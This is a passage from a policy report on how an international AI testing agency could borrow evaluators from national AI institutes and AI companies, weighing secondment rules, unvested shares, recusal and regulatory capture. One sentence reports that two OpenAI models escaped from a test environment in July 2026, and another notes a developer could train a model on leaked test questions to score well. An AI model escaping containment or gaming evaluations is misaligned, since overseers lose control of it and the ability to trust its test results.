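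National security makes loans harder still. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run some national security tests, because these require "access to very sensitive knowledge". A specialist who checks whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may know things that the lender will not share with an international agency. The institute might therefore lend people for less sensitive tests and keep the specialists the agency needs most.

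Experts on loan could also take information back to the governments that lent them. An evaluator may discover that a model can break into a widely used type of software, or that its safeguards fail when someone phrases a request in a certain way. Both discoveries would interest an intelligence service, and the lending institute would not have to ask for them, since the evaluator would still know them when the loan ended. Confidentiality rules help, but a developer may still hesitate to give access to its systems to someone who will be working for a foreign government next year.

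### Thirty evaluators from five institutes

Every loan also weakens a small team at home. Suppose an agency needs 30 full-time evaluators and asks each of five institutes to lend 3 per cent of its technical staff, which seems modest.

AISI, with about 90 technical staff, would lend 2.7 people. The AI Office's safety unit would lend at most 1.2, if all of its roughly 40 staff were technical. Comparable figures for the other institutes are hard to find, so the table uses these two as a guide to the other institutes' size.

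| The five institutes | Technical staff in total | People on loan at 3% | Share needed to supply 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the size of AISI, four the size of the EU safety unit | 250 | 7.5 | 12% |
| All five the size of AISI | 450 | 13.5 | 6.7% |
| Large enough for 3% to supply 30 | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

Even five institutes as large as AISI would supply fewer than half of the 30 evaluators. To supply all 30, they would need an average of 200 technical staff each, more than twice what AISI had in 2025. Three per cent of all 250 staff at AISI is 7.5 people, so five such institutes would supply 37 if everyone were counted, but many institute staff do not test models.

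The institutes could instead agree to lend six people each, which would take one in 15 of AISI's technical staff and nearly one in seven people from a unit the size of the EU's. If each institute lent the same percentage of its staff, Britain alone would provide more than a third of the secondees in the table's first row, while also coordinating the network and running the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.

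The agency would also have to keep replacing the experts on loan. If each loan lasted two years, it would need 15 new people a year, and after six years 90 people would have served, as many as AISI's entire technical staff in 2025. Some would return more useful than before, having worked with models and methods that were new to their institute. Others would take jobs with developers during the loan, and their institute would lose them for good.

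A realistic agency might therefore borrow seven to 13 of its 30 evaluators, or about a quarter to two-fifths of the team, and hire the rest. The lower share is close to that at the headquarters of the EU's diplomatic service, while the higher one would put the agency at risk of a staff shortage each time a group of loans ended. Hiring about 20 people directly looks feasible, since the AI Office found 27 technology specialists in two rounds even though it could hire only EU citizens and had to offer Commission salaries. An agency open to every nationality would have more candidates to choose from, provided its members agreed to pay for the posts.

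The loans would probably be most useful at the beginning, when two or three people from each of the larger institutes could set up the first tests, train the permanent staff and leave before the agency came to depend on them. The IAEA describes a cost-free expert's job in similar terms, as a defined task with an end date. Short loans would also be much easier for the institutes than supplying a third of an agency's evaluators year after year.

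## Engineers on loan from AI companies

National AI institutes could probably supply a quarter to two-fifths of a 30-person evaluation team. An agency that wanted to borrow more experts would have to ask the companies that build AI models.

### What the companies know

In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, studied how the US government could find help in an AI emergency and argued for borrowing experts from AI companies. It found that most of the necessary expertise is outside government. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on AI safety and security, while the government's own teams are small and overstretched. Matching company salaries for hundreds of permanent specialists would cost too much, and people still working on the newest models have the most current knowledge.

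Much of what these engineers know is unlikely to be in any published paper. An engineer who has trained a leading model knows which shortcuts developers take before a deadline, which test results look good for the wrong reasons, and which internal documents would reveal a problem. An agency with legal powers can demand those documents, but it first has to know they exist.

The schemes that offer evidence so far all serve national governments, and the institute's recommendations are only for the US government. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested letting a few experts with industry ties join the panel's working groups, because people in industry have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks". This would put company staff on a committee that writes reports, a much more modest step than lending an engineer to a testing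 laboratory.

### The US Tech Force

The largest recent scheme is the US Tech Force. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched it in December 2025 to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies, typically for two years. The scheme began with about 25 partner companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and OPM later added others, such as Cisco and Scale AI. The partners offer training, nominate employees for temporary government service and consider Tech Force members for jobs afterwards.

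Most of the recruits are early-career government employees, not secondees. They have no job waiting for them, though the companies have promised to consider them. The secondees are managers from partner companies. OPM wanted more than 100 of them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). They take unpaid leave and draw a government salary, but formally remain employees of their companies. They can also keep their shares, as Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026) reported.

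Technology companies pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that "vest", or become the employees' property, in instalments as long as they stay with the company. US law forbids federal employees to accept outside pay for their government work, so the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) asked the Justice Department whether units that vest during government service count as such pay.

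In March 2026 the Justice Department said that company stock units that vest while an employee is working for the government generally do not violate 18 U.S.C. § 209. *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) reasons that the company awarded the units earlier, for earlier work, and that they would vest on the same dates if the employee took leave for another reason. In its example, a company awards units in December 2024 that vest quarterly over three years, and the employee starts a year in government in January 2026. Four of the 12 instalments vest during that year. If the whole award were worth $600,000, the employee would receive $200,000 in company shares that year.

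Under the department's conditions, companies should make any discretionary awards before they nominate someone. New awards during government service could be illegal, as could health insurance that the company does not offer to people on comparable leave.

It also relied on facts that OPM had told it to assume. The company is large, publicly traded and has many kinds of customer. The employee works on separate technical projects, makes no policy and stays out of "any matter affecting their origin company". The department did not consider shares in start-ups. Few of these assumptions would hold for an engineer on loan from a young AI company to test AI models.

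Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, doubted that people who advise on AI while holding AI stock could easily stay out of such matters. "In the Bush administration, this would have been a no-go," he told Nextgov/FCW. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing technologists it had pushed out with people who might still be beholden to a company.

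Scott Kupor, OPM's director and a former venture capitalist, told Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, that the government should accept "some modicum of risk" to bring in people with different experience. As one safeguard, he said, OPM would not let someone from a company make purchasing decisions.

About 500 engineers had started work by 17 November 2026, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). In June the number was about 60. Kupor's total includes people who did not come from companies, so it is a poor measure of how well the loans have worked. But it shows that a government offering two-year jobs can take most of a year to fill half of them, even with the industry's support.

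Kupor's own investments have also drawn a complaint. CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026) says he promoted the trading company Robinhood as a Tech Force partner while he owned its shares. In June 2026 he reported selling at least $1.7 million of them. An OPM spokesperson said he had not needed to sell because OPM has no financial relationship with Robinhood. Nobody has established that he broke a rule, but the complaint identifies a risk that rules for secondees miss, which is that the host's own managers may own shares in the companies they choose as partners.

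### Part-time officers and British secondees

The US Army borrows technology executives without asking them to leave their companies. In June 2025 it announced a reserve unit in which they would serve part-time as senior advisers on particular projects, according to its *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). Sandboxx's *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* reports that the first four members included the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. The other two, Kevin Weil and Bob McGrew, have both held senior posts at OpenAI. All four became lieutenant colonels.

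Three more tech executives joined Detachment 201 a year later, after the Army cut about a year from its procedure for commissioning civilians, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* notes that the executives' companies hold billions of dollars in defence contracts.

Officers who never left their companies don't need a right to return, and they still have reasons to care about the company's sales. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reports that the executives did not have to promise to stay out of future defence business. Army officials insisted that the executives would take no part in decisions on contracts, but there was almost no systematic oversight of this. A ban on contract decisions also does not cover advice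 about what the Army should want, which may be worth more to a supplier than a vote on a single bid.

Britain's technology ministry chose people with weaker commercial ties for its Expert Exchange, which began in 2023 and places secondees in policy teams for up to nine months. The ministry found the first ones, mid-career academics and engineers, through the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, and said it was also working to bring in people from industry. In British secondments, the lender typically bills the host for the secondee's salary, but the ministry had not yet confirmed to Tech Monitor that it would pay this way.

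Rob Anderson, a former secondee from IBM, told Tech Monitor what a company employee can offer. About 12 years earlier, he had joined the Cabinet Office team that dealt with large suppliers, while the government reimbursed IBM for his salary. Because he had worked for a supplier, he could help officials negotiate better deals. But an employee who went back to a supplier would know as much about the government's tactics as he had known about suppliers'.

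An exchange programme at the US Department of Defense has rules meant to prevent this. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021), company employees must disclose their finances and may not see non-public information of business value or supervise the department's staff. Their companies may not recover their salaries through later contracts. These limits appear stricter than Detachment 201's, but they also rule out much of the work an AI agency would want an engineer to do.

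### Borrowing in an emergency

The Institute for Law & AI compared the legal routes by which the US government could bring in outside experts during a crisis, such as the theft of a model's weights or an AI agent spreading across computer networks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act provides the route closest to secondment and lets the lending organization pay all, some or none of the cost. But it excludes for-profit companies, so the government could use it to borrow staff from non-profits that test AI models, such as METR, but not from Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

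Two other routes are open to company employees. Consultants can come from anywhere but may not do work that an agency's regular staff already do. Appointments under a set of rules called Schedule A allow a wider range of work, but the government must pay the whole salary. Even these fast routes routinely take three to six months, and according to the study, a crisis would require people within days or weeks.

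A "special government employee" is subject to looser conflict-of-interest rules, may serve up to 130 days in a year, and can keep collecting a company salary even when the government also pays. The study proposes using this existing status for a national AI reserve corps, whose members would get security clearances in advance, train together and have job protection like that of military reservists. It also suggests extending the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies, with safeguards against undue influence.

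Short service gives an expert fewer chances to favour a company, but it also gives the host less time to notice a conflict of interest and deal with it. Companies may also be unwilling to release engineers, because an emergency that makes an engineer valuable to the government will probably make her valuable to her employer too.

An agency may not need engineers on loan when a developer's model escapes from a test environment, as two of OpenAI's did in July 2026. The developer's own engineers presumably understand the model best, and the agency could require the developer to send them to explain what happened. They would speak openly for their company, so the agency would not have to pretend that they had stopped working for it. Borrowed engineers would be more useful in emergencies involving stolen or openly available models, where no single developer is responsible.

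### An engineer offered to a testing agency

Suppose an international agency tests AI models from several developers and has adopted the European Commission's secondment rules. One developer offers the agency an engineer who has worked at the company for three years and holds unvested shares in it. She would test her employer's models and those of its rivals.

The engineer has worked for her employer for well over the 12 months that the European Commission requires. But her employer does not qualify, because it is a private, for-profit company. If she is American, she will also need an exemption from the nationality rule, which normally limits secondments to people from the EU, the four EFTA countries and certain candidate countries.

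Pay is another obstacle. The American scheme puts company employees on unpaid leave to weaken their ties to the company, but the Commission requires the employer to keep paying the salary throughout. That makes sense for civil servants, because a ministry should not save money by sending its staff away. For a company engineer, it would preserve a tie that the agency wants to weaken.

She would also fail the test on financial interests, which bars a stake large enough to impair her independence. She keeps a claim to shares and acquires more each quarter. The rule does not mention unvested shares, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that US ethics officials see a potential conflict as soon as an employee is awarded them. An award worth a year's salary or more is surely large enough to count.

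Assigning the engineer only to rivals' models would not remove the conflict of interest. If she finds a serious fault in a competitor's model, its release may be delayed and her shares in her employer may rise, so she could gain from a bad result even if she is honest. Neither she nor her employer could honestly sign the required declaration that they know of no reason why she should not do the job.

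The rules on later duties would hardly restrain her, and they don't stop her from returning to the developer as soon as her secondment ends. The explicit ban on disclosing information is in a list of duties that apply "during the period of secondment". Afterwards, the decision relies on more general duties of loyalty and discretion. Trade-secret law might also protect the rivals, but they would first have to discover that she had used what she knew.

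The agency's head could still admit our engineer if he or she had the personnel commissioner's power to make exceptions, but an exception would waive only the requirements on employers. The engineer would still have to give up her shares or do different work, and the agency would still have to deal with her return to an employer that competes with the companies she had tested.

### The same engineer as teacher and drafter

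Now suppose the agency instead asks her to spend six months teaching its permanent staff how developers train a model, how safeguards fail and how to read a test log. She would see no confidential files and take no part in testing any company's model.

Her employer would still fail, so she would need the exception, but the agency could defend granting it. Her shares would hardly depend on the quality of her lessons, and she could sign the declaration honestly. When she left, she would take little with her except an idea of how competent the agency's staff were. She might still teach her employer's methods as normal and other companies' methods as odd. A second teacher from a rival or a university would help with that bias.

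A post drafting standards can create a conflict of interest that is easy to miss, because a standard applies to every developer and names none. The engineer's employer may already meet one version of the standard and need a year of work to meet another. According to CREW, American ethics rules cover policy that focuses on a small, identifiable class of companies as well as decisions about a single company. They would probably cover a standard for the few developers of the most capable models.

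Recusal does not work for a loaned engineer who is helping to write a general standard, because she cannot withdraw from only the parts that affect her employer. She would also know months before her employer's rivals what the agency was likely to require. To get her knowledge, the agency could instead ask her to comment on drafts as her company's representative. It could then publish her comments and invite other companies to reply.

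| | Testing models | Training staff | Drafting standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Unvested shares | Fail, even for tests of rivals | Probably acceptable | Fail if the standard affects her company's costs or sales |
| Written declaration | She could not honestly sign it | She could sign it | She could not honestly sign it |
| What she could take back | Rivals' secrets | Little | Early knowledge of the rules |
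| Would the exception be enough? | No | Probably | No |

### Leave, shares and recusal

If an engineer takes unpaid leave, the company stops paying her salary, but the agency has to pay her instead, so she is no longer free staff. The Commission's rules would also have to change to allow this. She would still have the right to return to her old job, which makes secondment attractive to her but is a conflict of interest even if she owns no shares in the company. The US Department of Energy's *Ethics for Prospective DOE Employees* tells new staff to stay out of matters affecting an organization with which they have "an arrangement for future employment". The Office of Government Ethics applies a similar ban to anyone who still holds an outside position, paid or unpaid.

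Selling shares works well when an expert holds a few vested shares in a listed company. It works less well for the people an AI agency would want. The US National Academies pointed out in 2005 that shares in small technology companies often have no ready buyers, that a forced sale may come before the shares have gained most of their value, and that holders cannot sell unvested options.

A blind trust, in which a manager runs the engineer's investments without telling her what they are, has the same weakness. She knows which shares went into it, and until the manager sells them she can guess that they are still there. The manager cannot sell unvested shares either.

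A cleaner solution would be for the company to replace the unvested shares with a fixed sum before the loan begins. The engineer would then gain nothing if the share price rose. But the payment would have to follow a general company policy, because a special bonus for people who work at the agency would look like a reward for what they might do there.

The Tech Force relies most on recusal, which suits a government with thousands of projects, but a testing agency has far fewer. Suppose an agency runs four tests a year for each of five developers. An engineer on loan from one of them could work on 16 of the 20 tests if she had to avoid only her employer's. If she also had to avoid tests that might help her employer by hurting a rival, she could work on none.

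Borrowing one engineer from each of the five developers would seem fairer. Under simple recusal, employees of a company's four competitors would then test its model. They would have good reason to look hard for faults, which might make the tests thorough, but they would also learn a competitor's secrets, and probably no developer would agree to that.

### Shared funds, waiting periods and caps

A shared fund would remove the link between a company and a particular post. Developers would pay into the fund, and the agency would decide which jobs to fill and whom to hire. No company could then offer an expert on the subject it cared about most. The IAEA is already exploring a fund for company contributions.

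Developers could all threaten to stop voluntary payments after a severe report, so a compulsory fee would be safer. Foundations could also contribute, as they already can when non-profit organizations lend staff to the US government, but a foundation may have its own views on AI policy. Whichever source is used, the engineer would still have her shares and her job at home.

Waiting periods restrict what people may do after they leave public office. Armangau and Vasques report in *Private and public office* that former European commissioners may not lobby for two years, and former members of the European Parliament for six months. In 2022 the European Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should temporarily bar competition officials from related private jobs if it could not monitor what they did there. Nicholas Banasevic left the Commission's competition department for a law firm and later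 became Microsoft's head of competition and regulation for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He may never work on legal cases he handled at the Commission.

For a secondee, a long wait before returning to her employer would defeat the purpose of the loan. A one-year loan followed by a one-year wait would keep our engineer away from her work for two years, which is a long time in AI, and someone would have to pay her during the second. It seems more practical to let her return at once but keep her off products that compete directly with the models she tested, perhaps for a year. Her employer would have to agree to this in advance, and the agency would need a way to check compliance.

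Morse and colleagues propose limiting the number of people with industry ties on the UN panel. Each of its four working groups would have 15 to 20 experts, and no more than three of them could have ties to industry or civil society, so people with industry ties would hold at most a fifth of the seats. The main committee would exclude current company employees and anyone who earned significant consulting fees from companies, but it would admit former employees.

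The cap suits a group that argues over a text, because 12 or more independent members can outnumber three. But the working groups would decide by consensus, so a single member might still be able to hold up a report. The proposal reduces this risk by asking groups to present all credible positions. Numbers matter less in a laboratory, because one tester out of 30 can copy down a rival's training method.

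That makes access limits essential. A rule like the Pentagon's, which keeps company staff away from information of business value, would exclude our engineer from most tests of unreleased models. She could still build testing tools and try them on models whose weights anyone can download. Permanent staff would then use the tools on companies' confidential models. The agency would also have to keep some of its test questions from her. Otherwise her employer could train its next model to answer them, and the agency could learn little from a good score.

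### Capture or ignorance

Critics of these loans fear capture, in which an agency gradually comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check. This can happen even when the experts are honest, because if most of them come from the same few firms, they may share those firms' view of what counts as an acceptable risk. The German politician Alexandra Geese voiced a cruder version of the fear when a former Meta lobbyist joined a European Parliament committee that deals with technology. She wondered whether the new member would serve citizens or her old employer.

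Supporters of these loans fear an agency that cannot understand the models it checks. Such an agency would also depend on companies, because it would have to believe what they said about their own models. The political scientist Adam Chalmers told Armangau and Vasques that most moves between government and business are "quite harmless and boring", which is probably true of the average official. It is less reassuring for an agency with perhaps five companies to supervise and a few dozen technical staff, because almost every move would be to or from a company it tests.

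Whether an agency benefits from borrowing engineers depends largely on the staff it already has. The Institute for Law & AI points to a US rule that an agency using contractors for sensitive work must have enough knowledgeable staff of its own to evaluate the work and come up with alternatives. An agency with 20 good permanent evaluators could learn a great deal from two company engineers and notice when their advice favoured an employer. A new agency with three evaluators would need the engineers much more but be far less able to notice such bias.

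That is a reason to recruit former company employees outright before borrowing current ones. Many people are reluctant to leave a technology company because they would usually forfeit their unvested shares. In the Justice Department's example, the employee joined the government with eight of the 12 instalments still to come. On a $600,000 award, that is $400,000, so an agency could compensate ten such engineers for about $4 million. Awards at the leading AI companies may be several times larger, and member states might well balk at paying such sums to people who are already well off. But the agency would pay this compensation only once for each engineer, and none of them would have a job at a developer to go back to.
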